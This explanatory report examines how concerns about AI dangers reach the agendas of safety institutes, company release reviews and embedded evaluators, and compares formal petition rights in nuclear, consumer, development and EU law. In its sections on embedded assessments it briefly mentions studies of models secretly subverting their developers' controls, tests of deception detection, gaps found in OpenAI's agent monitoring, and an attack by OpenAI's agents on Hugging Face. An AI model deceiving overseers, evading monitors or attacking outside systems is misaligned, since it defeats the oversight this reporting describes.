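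Under the reported terms, outsiders have no way to propose an item. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expected the companies to set up a body to regulate themselves. He predicted that, left alone, they would measure whether AI can develop itself, what it can do in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, and how well people can control it. He wanted civil society groups to nominate an organisation that would tell the companies which harms most worried those groups. Under his proposal, public-interest groups would also advise on standards, and if the companies refused a request, the groups could say so publicly or take it to a government overseer.

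That would be an improvement, but the nominated organisation would itself become a gatekeeper, like the humanitarian organisations that Carpenter studied. Nguyen also suggested admitting businesses that use AI, but he named only finance and health care, so the engineer's employer could not join until membership was widened further.

### Counting what policy documents cover

Researchers have looked for neglected dangers more systematically by counting how often policy documents address each one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, studied more than 950 AI governance documents. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to rate every document's coverage of the risks on MIT's list.

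Security weaknesses, privacy, unreliable performance and lack of transparency were among the best-covered subjects. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found the least coverage of AI welfare and rights, risks from several AI systems interacting, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

These rankings are rough. "Governance failure" also came near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns against relying on that result because the language model interpreted the category poorly. The model also tended to find coverage wherever a document used governance language. The classifier was checked on only six documents, which may have included nothing about interacting AI systems. The collection is mainly US government proposals, most of them federal, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

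Even an accurate count would leave out proposals that failed before publication. Suppose 20 of the 950 documents cover interacting AI systems. The count would be the same whether people had tried to include the subject in 20 documents and always succeeded, or had tried in 200 and failed in 180.

Low coverage can also have innocent causes. The MIT researchers suggested that some topics are newer to policy debate, lack a technical or legal framework, or fit poorly with the concepts regulators already use. Older law may cover a danger without mentioning AI, as competition law does with some kinds of concentrated power. Some readers will also think AI welfare deserves little space. If they are right, its position near the bottom reflects sound screening.

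A count of the tests that institutes run would be better evidence of their agendas than the text of laws, since a law can mention a danger that nobody tests for. Outsiders cannot complete such a count for the United States while the review framework is confidential.

### The case for a short list

Araujo and colleagues gave a good reason for keeping an institute's remit narrow. Agencies that already oversee a sector are better placed to deal with AI's effects there, while the most advanced models change so fast that governments need specialists to keep up with them. An institute with a dozen staff would probably do most of its testing badly if it tried to test everything.

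Some work also depends on secret information. Britain's institute works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and CAISI's partners include the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. These partners may share more with an institute that limits itself to security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) presented the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was moving towards using advanced AI in its own defence and security services. The government said its purpose was to assess risks. Even so, testers who rely on the military for expertise are likely to learn most about the dangers the military already worries about.

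A narrow remit may also help an institute survive a change of government. Lutnick's remarks about censorship suggest that he would not have tolerated a programme of bias tests. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission, with support from both parties. But no American institute kept a broad remit under the same administration, so we can't tell whether narrowing the work saved the institute. The argument fits Britain less well, because Kyle presented the change as a logical next step rather than a way to save the institute.

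The main argument against a short list is that it tends to contain whatever testers can already measure. Cyber, biological and chemical dangers appear in both governments' announcements, in the accord and in Europe's code. They may be listed because they are the most serious, because they are the easiest to score, or because people who write a new list start from an old one.

One way to separate these explanations is to see whether institutes soon adopt a good test for a neglected danger once somebody invents it. If they do, they probably lacked only a method. A missing method does not explain the neglect of bias, because researchers could already measure whether a model was prejudiced against people who wrote in a particular dialect when Kyle excluded the subject. Difficulty of measurement is a much more plausible explanation for the neglect of the centralisation of power, and an institute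 that tests models may be the wrong body to study it. Such an institute has a stronger case for studying interacting AI systems, because testers could do so in a laboratory if they had access to several companies' models at once.

An institute could keep its main subjects and reserve some time for others. In the earlier example, a tenth of the testers' time would be 12 person-days per model. The testers would have to spend that much less time on their existing tests, but after five models they would have built the password test.

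## Case reports on internal review at AI companies

Companies largely decide for themselves when a new model is ready for release, and outsiders see little of the evidence they use. The largest developers' safety frameworks describe how they decide, but outsiders have had to learn what happens in practice from employees who fell out with the company, journalists who obtained internal memos and, since 2026, assessors whom the companies have let in.

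### The route to a release decision

Internal review at OpenAI starts with a list of three dangers in the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which it rewrote in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that improves itself. Staff test whether a model has reached a "High" or a "Critical" threshold for each danger. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends safeguards, and top management approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI does not release a model that has reached "High" until the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

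OpenAI tracks a danger only if there is a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability that would cause the harm must also be measurable. The harm must be worse than anything people could have done with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreparable. The water-company engineer's concern about retained passwords would probably fail the severity condition.

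OpenAI's advisory group considers changes to the list of dangers, and top management decides. The company takes outside advice when it thinks this is appropriate, but outsiders have no right to propose a danger and get an answer. In the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI set up a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns", or dangers nobody had listed yet. The 2025 version instead has a second list, for dangers that could be severe but do not yet meet all the conditions.

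Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework do much the same job.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the list | Top management, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" | The company, which reviews its framework periodically |
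| Who sees the full evidence | The advisory group and top management | Senior management, with reports to the board | Internal safety councils |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a deputy | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | An internal governance body |
| If a model reaches a listed threshold | It stays back until safeguards are good enough | The company judges the risk and defends its judgement in a published Risk Report | It stays back from general release until the body accepts the safety case |

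OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't release a model that crosses the threshold for a listed danger until somebody approves it. An unlisted danger prevents release only if somebody steps in to stop it. Whoever controls the list therefore also decides whether the supporters or the opponents of a release have to persuade the other side.

The companies can change these defaults too. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise that it would stop if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did.

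### Persuasion and manipulation

In 2025 two of these companies made opposite decisions about similar dangers. OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023. In April it removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, saying the danger did not meet its conditions for inclusion. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), its limits on using them for political campaigns, and its investigations of influence operations.

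In September 2025 Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that could be misused to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company said its own research had identified ways generative AI manipulates people and had made it possible to test for them.

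The two companies may have agreed about the facts. OpenAI's old category covered persuasion in general, while Google DeepMind's covers only severe cases. OpenAI also required harm to be immediate or beyond repair, which fits an epidemic better than a slow change in public opinion. Its conditions may have excluded persuasion before anyone looked at the evidence, much as the AI Act's definition of systemic risk favoured loss of control over discrimination.

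OpenAI also had something to gain from the change. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for every other danger it tracked, and under the old rules a "high" rating would have blocked a release. But even if OpenAI was trying to make releases easier, it left a large obstacle in place by keeping biological weapons on the list. Three months after the change, it applied its "High" safeguards to a new agent because of that danger.

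OpenAI published the change and its reasons, so this was a rejection rather than a nondecision. The change still had a practical effect, because the company's investigations and its limits on political campaigning apply mostly after release, and neither requires anyone to hold back a model that has become too persuasive.

European rules partly reversed OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its own list of risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, covers systemic risks under the EU AI Act. OpenAI also signed Europe's code of practice, which requires it to assess four risks, including manipulation.

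### Review before publication

Employees can also make a concern public in a research paper, but companies review papers before their staff submit them. The best-known dispute over such a review was at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team there, had written a paper on large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper warned about the models' energy use and the prejudices they absorbed from their training text.

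The authors had already sent the paper to a conference when Google told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that reviewers had received it a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Gebru's supporters replied with figures from Google's review system showing that reviewers had received nearly half of all papers with a day's notice or less.

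That comparison is good evidence against the complaint about lateness, because Google evidently approved other late papers. It doesn't address Dean's criticism of the content, which could have been both sincere and convenient for a company building such models. The same month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had told some authors to "strike a positive tone". The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the most widely discussed in its field, partly because of the dispute.

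In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One employee described a blocked paper that would have shown Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its rivals.

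The same employee also described a blocked paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which managers feared would look hostile. If that is right, the review suppressed bad news about a competitor as well as about Google. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses and said it gives the affected company time to fix them before publication. Google DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

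In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, had warned colleagues in a farewell message that his team was under pressure to advocate for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. A spokesman said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

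These two reports rely heavily on unnamed sources and on papers nobody outside the companies has read, so readers can't judge whether the papers were sound. Companies have an innocent reason to delay some papers, since a competitor could copy a useful method. That reason applies much less to a paper on jobs or on a model's faults. An outsider could look for interested exclusion by comparing how long a company holds back flattering and unflattering papers that are equally useful to competitors.

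### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety.

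Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak told the Associated Press that talking to METR was the job, and that the company had objected to how it was done.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can reasonably keep some secrets, and an employee who shares them with an evaluator may break the rules with good motives. But if the rules forbid sharing what the evaluator needs, enforcing them also limits what the evaluator can find. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules that covered them to judge between the accounts. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated employees who shared equally sensitive material for commercial reasons.

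The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The communications could have that effect whatever OpenAI's reason for firing them. Junior employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator may decide to say nothing, like the school administrators in Springdale. Whistleblower laws may not reassure them, since these laws mainly protect reports to the authorities or to an employer, and METR is neither.

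### METR's place at Anthropic

An assessor who works inside a company and can examine the evidence directly relies less on an employee willing to take that risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people.

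*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the main terms of the arrangement. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

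These terms help get new concerns onto the agenda, because staff can tell METR about problems it had not thought to ask about. Anthropic still makes the release decision. METR can publish a warning, but it can't put an item before the company's board or delay a model.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not match what Altman had promised.

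| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; what employees tell them needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
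| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information and delay publication, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

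Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. This gives its concerns a direct route to people with authority over the company, though not to a public decision. How useful that route is depends on the committee. In a September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, saw early signs that the nonprofit behind the company was not exercising enough oversight.

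The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its users, the committee will learn of it, but outsiders will not know to ask about it.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

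By early December, Apollo Research was in dispute with OpenAI over what it could examine. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had set out to study whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, then complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training".

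*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the accusation a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding. If Meinke is right, OpenAI can leave most of the four questions unanswered without refusing any of them. The public knows about the dispute because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. That right does not widen the scope of the work, but it lets others challenge what was left out.

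### What METR saw and could not publish

The best evidence on redaction comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only narrow categories.

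METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow Anthropic down.

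Anthropic also gave a safety reason for the redactions. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing a recipe for it would make the danger worse. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so readers can't tell from the stated reason which motive mattered more.

Anthropic also narrowed the review midway by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is closer to a nondecision than the redactions are, because METR had started on the question and an identifiable step stopped it. The reason could have been a lack of time or an unwelcome answer. Outsiders know about the change only because METR disclosed it.

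METR admitted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These disclosures let readers take the pressures on METR into account but don't remove those pressures.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public Risk Report with the private version. The public version, released in August, described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more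 informative to readers.

A company's own measurement can determine whether it has to put a danger on its agenda at all. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An earlier review shows that outside criticism can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

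On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report's redactions. A week later White (2026), the head of the company's British office, refused to provide the full report. White conceded that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Anthropic could let Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company, read the full report in confidence. The institute could then check METR's conclusions without revealing anything to competitors.

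### Concerns settled out of sight

Almost all of these cases became public because somebody was unhappy enough to speak or had negotiated the right to, so they are a poor sample of how companies handle concerns. Suppose staff at one company raise 200 concerns in a year. The company acts on 150, rightly sets aside 40 and wrongly sets aside ten. If five of the wrongly set aside concerns become public, along with two of the rightly set aside ones and none of those acted on, outsiders will hear of seven disputes, and the company was wrong in five of them. They might conclude that it mishandles most concerns, when it mishandled one in 20.

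A lack of public disputes can also mislead, because concerns that staff are too frightened to raise leave no record, as with Carpenter's lost causes. A company without such disputes may have good review or frightened staff. Comparing companies by their scandals could even count against the one whose employees feel safest complaining.

Some concerns lead to repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several. Bot Mutiny also reports that OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected systems in use, but that METR had not verified this. If OpenAI's own staff had found the gaps, the public might never have heard about them or the repairs.

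Embedded assessors could provide a better sample if companies let them. METR could draw 50 concerns at random from those that Anthropic's staff raised in a year, follow each to its outcome and publish only the totals, so that the company could keep its technical secrets. The totals would show how many concerns reached someone with the power to act, how many led to a change, and how many stopped because nobody had time. They would still miss concerns that employees never wrote down, so the assessors would also have to interview people who had kept quiet.

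## How well formal rights to raise a question have worked

Someone who warns an AI company about a danger usually depends on the company's goodwill for an answer. In a few other fields, outsiders have a formal right to put a question to an institution and get a reply. Four of these rights, in nuclear safety, consumer protection, development lending and European law-making, have been in use long enough to leave a record.

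### Petitions to the nuclear regulator

Under section 2.206 of its rules, anyone may ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or to take other action. Petitioners must supply facts, but they don't have to live near the plant or use a particular form. A board of NRC staff recommends whether to accept the petition, and the petitioner can address the board. The director of the responsible office must then start proceedings or explain the refusal in writing "within a reasonable time", according to the rule as posted on CustomsMobile. The NRC's *Desktop Guide* sets staff targets of 90 days to acknowledge or close a petition, 120 more to propose a decision, and 45 after the comment period to issue it.

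How often petitions to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) succeed depends on what counts as success. In *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process* (2018), Ginsberg, a lawyer for the nuclear industry's trade association, counted 412 petitions since 1975. The NRC had granted 95 of them at least in part, denied 51 but taken some action on the subject, and denied the other 266. Ginsberg concluded that 35 per cent, the first two groups combined, had led to new action by the NRC's staff.

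A panel of the NRC's own judges had been much less impressed by similar figures in 2012. The judges had asked for a list of petitions that won the substantive relief requested, and staff listed 142 out of 387. In the NRC Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order*, the judges objected that the list included every case in which staff took any action, much of it "patently not substantive". Some of the action came before the petition. The NRC had granted only two petitions in whole, and one of those only required the plant's owner to file a report.

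Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group in that case, pointed out that petitions often ask the NRC first to look into a problem and then to fix it. A petition "granted in part" may therefore have led only to an inquiry, though an inquiry does put the concern on the agenda.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found further faults. None of the 38 petitions from the 2013 to 2016 fiscal years had led to an order. Staff found the criteria for rejecting petitions hard to apply. For example, they could reject a petition because a "proceeding" was under way, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Petitioners complained that the staff who had made a decision also judged petitions against it. Petitioners also have no right to have a refusal reviewed. The commissioners may review one on their own initiative, but American courts have generally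 declined to do so.

Ginsberg argued that a lack of orders is a poor measure of the process, because an order is the most extreme remedy, and that petitions often concern problems the NRC has already found by other means. If so, the NRC was right to refuse many of them. This is hard to check. The NRC promised in 2003 to assess the process periodically, but the auditors found no sign that it had.

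Even an unsuccessful petitioner learns who stopped the petition and when. In a case that entered the process in December 2023, NRC staff told the petitioners on 1 February that one complaint, about the misuse of decommissioning funds, had passed the first screening. Four weeks later, staff said the review board's initial view was against accepting the petition. The water-company engineer who wrote to a standards committee about stored passwords would get no such updates.

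### Complaints by consumer groups

Far fewer people can use Britain's super-complaint, under section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002. It lets a designated consumer body complain that a market feature appears to be significantly harming consumers. Under *Super-complaints to OFT* (2007), an earlier text of that section, the Office of Fair Trading had 90 days to publish a response saying whether it would act and why. The Competition and Markets Authority now has this duty. According to the government guide *What are super-complaints*, the results can range from voluntary changes by an industry to enforcement or a full market investigation.

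Consumer bodies have sent only about 15 super-complaints to the competition authority since 2002, but some had large effects. *How Super-Complaints Have Shaped UK Legislation and Regulation* (Rankin, 2024) lists complaints about payment protection insurance, surcharges for paying by card, and "loyalty penalties", which make existing customers pay more than new ones. The charity Citizens Advice complained about the insurance in 2005, and the competition authorities eventually stopped lenders from selling it at the same time as a loan. Citizens Advice complained about loyalty penalties in 2018, and the financial regulator banned them in home and motor insurance from 2022.

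Other complaints failed. In 2009 the Campaign for Real Ale objected to contracts that oblige pub tenants to buy beer from their landlord. The Office of Fair Trading declined to act, and reached the same conclusion when it looked again after the campaign appealed. In 2015 Parliament passed a law to protect tenants of the largest pub companies. The regulator may still have been right, since it was deciding whether the contracts harmed drinkers, not tenants.

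The good results are partly due to how few bodies can complain. A consumer body with a reputation to protect will bring few weak cases, so the results can't be credited to the 90-day rule alone. Gaining the right to complain is also slow. Business Companion's *Consultation on Consumer Scotland's super-complaint application* (2025) describes a public consultation on whether Consumer Scotland, an official consumer body, should have the right. The evidence of its independence included two years of its annual reports and accounts. The engineer would have to persuade a designated body to take up her concern, and it could turn her away, as the leading disarmament organisations turned away opponents of autonomous weapons.

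### Complaints against the World Bank

The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people who believe a project is harming them because the Bank broke its own policies. Its three members report to the Bank's board instead of its managers. Each member serves a single five-year term, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. Managers have 21 working days to answer a complaint, and the Panel then advises the board on whether to investigate.

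The Panel had received 128 complaints and investigated 36 by its 25th year. By May 2026 it had received 186 complaints, according to IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). After an investigation, managers draw up an action plan for the board to approve. Since 2016 they have reported on these plans twice a year, and the Panel publishes the reports. The latest is the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). NRC petitioners receive no similar reports on whether promised repairs were made.

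In April 2025, the Inspection Panel announced that the board had approved a plan for a tourism project around a national park in Tanzania, where villagers had complained of evictions and violence. The Bank had suspended payments a year earlier, while the Panel was still investigating. Campaigners had also publicised the case, so the complaint may not be the only reason the Bank acted.

Even Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, two law professors who helped to establish the Panel, call the Bank's complaint bodies a mixed success in the IPS article. They praise a case about risks to women and children near a road in Uganda. But when the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which handles complaints about the Bank's private-sector lending, found breaches at a coal plant in India, the lender ignored the finding. CAO (2025) reports that 88 per cent of its compliance recommendations entered the lender's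 action plans in its latest year. That is encouraging, but villagers also need the plans to be carried out.

A complaint to the Panel must allege that the Bank broke one of its existing policies. NRC petitions have much the same limit, since Ginsberg says they are no substitute for making rules and are not meant for general concerns. The engineer is complaining that a rule doesn't exist, so she would need something closer to a super-complaint, which doesn't require a broken rule, or a right to ask for new law.

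### A million signatures

The European Citizens' Initiative gives EU citizens a right to ask the European Commission for new law. The Brussels Times' *European Citizens’ Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices* describes the rules. At least seven EU citizens living in seven different member states register a proposal with the Commission, which first checks that the subject is within its powers. The organisers then have a year to collect a million signatures. If they succeed, the Commission must reply within six months, but it doesn't have to propose a law.

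The registration requirement has itself kept concerns out. In 2014 the European Commission refused to register the citizens' initiative Stop TTIP, which opposed trade agreements with the United States and Canada. The EU's General Court overturned the refusal in May 2017 (EU Reporter, *European court rules StopTTIP citizens initiative was a legitimate contribution*, 2017). By then the EU had signed the Canadian agreement.

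The European Commission has registered 127 European citizens' initiatives, according to The European Conservative's *15 Years of EU Citizens’ Initiative*. Fourteen had collected enough signatures by February 2026, and the Commission received a fifteenth in November. *From Petition to Policy* (Brandt, 2026) follows the ten that the Commission had answered by September 2025.

Two of the ten contributed to new law. Right2Water helped to keep water services out of a 2014 directive on public concessions, and the EU later strengthened access to drinking water. The campaign against the weedkiller glyphosate didn't get a ban, but the EU made the safety studies behind food regulation more open. Three others, on embryo research, animal experiments and minority rights, produced no new law. Four recent ones, on bees, shark fins, cosmetics and fur, mostly led to consultations, studies or references to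 laws already in preparation. The Commission withdrew one of those planned laws, on pesticides, in 2024.

Brandt found that initiatives do best when they fit what the Commission already plans. This may be because organisers timed them well, or because the Commission was about to act anyway.

The tenth initiative, End the Cage Age, won a promise from the Commission in 2021 to propose a ban on caging farm animals by the end of 2023. The Commission missed the date and refused to set another. The organisers sued, and the General Court of the European Union ruled in their favour on 25 November 2026. The judgment, *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026), requires the Commission to keep its timetable up to date for as long as it intends to act. The Commission could therefore escape the duty by announcing that it no longer intends to act.

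After reports of lobbying by large farming interests, the organisers also asked to see the Commission's file on the initiative (Apelblat, 2026, *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*). The court upheld the Commission's refusal, because the right to see a file does not cover the preparation of general laws. The organisers can therefore make the Commission set a new date, but they can't use the file to find out who persuaded it to miss the last one. The Commission now plans new rules for chickens before the end of 2026 and for pigs by the following July, but none for ducks or rabbits, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026).

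### Why some rights are more useful than others

| | NRC petition | Super-complaint | Inspection Panel | Citizens' initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Designated consumer bodies | People a Bank project may harm | Seven organisers with a million signatures |
| Time for a reply | "Reasonable", with staff targets | 90 days | 21 working days for managers' first answer | Six months |
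| Who replies | The regulator's own staff | A regulator, about other people's conduct | Managers, then a panel independent of them | The Commission |
| Uses | 412 by 2018 | About 15 to the competition authority | 186 by May 2026 | 127 registered, 15 with enough signatures |
| Results | Some action on 35%, but only two granted in whole by 2012 | Several large reforms, some refusals | 36 investigations from the first 128 complaints | Two of the first ten contributed to new law |

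These schemes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one rule, but the comparison does show that neither easy nor demanding entry requirements guarantee influence. The NRC's petition is the easiest to use, yet its users have the most reason to complain about the results, while collecting a million signatures can lead only to another consultation.

Who judges the complaint probably matters more. A super-complaint asks a regulator to examine somebody else's conduct, and the Inspection Panel doesn't answer to the managers it investigates. An NRC petitioner who thinks the staff made a mistake has to convince that same staff. The Commission likewise judges campaigners' requests to change its own plans.

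A reasoned public reply seldom changes the outcome by itself, but it gives people a decision they can contest instead of silence. The beer campaigners could appeal because the regulator had given its reasons, and the cage campaigners could sue because the Commission had published a date. Even a refusal would help the engineer, because others could check whether the committee had understood her.

### Letting outsiders choose the topics

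All four rights let outsiders add one item to an agenda that somebody else controls, but in a few schemes outsiders draw up the agenda themselves. The James Lind Alliance, a British body founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose questions for medical research. A partnership on one disease surveys these groups for questions, removes those that research has already answered, and holds a workshop to agree on a top ten.

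Patients and clinicians want different treatments studied from those that researchers choose. Sally Crowe and colleagues (2015) compared the treatments in the priorities of 14 partnerships with those in registered trials. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18 per cent of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, 37 per cent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 per cent of those in commercial ones. Companies favour drugs because they need trials to license them and can't sell an exercise routine in the same way. But the gap in non-commercial trials suggests that researchers' habits matter too.

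Some ranked questions have received funding. After a partnership on vitiligo, a skin condition, ranked its questions in 2010, Britain's public health research funder paid for a trial of light treatment and steroid cream with 517 patients. The results came out ten years after the ranking. One funded trial doesn't show how much difference a ranking makes, since the funder might have chosen the subject anyway. A better test would compare questions that just made a top ten with those that just missed it.

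Since 2019, German-speaking Belgium, a self-governing community of about 80,000 people, has had a permanent council of 24 citizens that chooses topics for citizens' assemblies. Council members are drawn by lot from people who have served in earlier assemblies, and assembly members are also drawn by lot. The first three assemblies dealt with care, inclusive schooling and housing. Parliament has to discuss each assembly's recommendations with that assembly's members and give reasons for any it rejects.

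Anyone there can propose a topic to the council with 100 signatures, or about one resident in 800. A European initiative needs a million, or about one in 450. The shares are not far apart, but the engineer could collect 100 signatures herself in a weekend, while a million would take an organisation. The council still decides which proposals to adopt, so she would face another gatekeeper, though one with no obvious stake in selling AI agents.

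### Rights to raise a concern about AI

Article 90 of the EU AI Act is one of the Act's two routes for bringing a danger in a general-purpose model to the Commission's AI Office. It lets a panel of independent scientists send a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate, but the article doesn't require it to do so or to publish a reply. An outsider can't send an alert and has to interest the panel first.

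Article 89 lets "downstream providers", companies that build a model into their own products, complain that the model's maker has broken the Act. The supplier of the waterworks agent could complain about the model inside it, but the water company could not, because it only uses the agent. The engineer could use Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. Both articles cover only breaches of existing rules, and neither sets a deadline for an answer.

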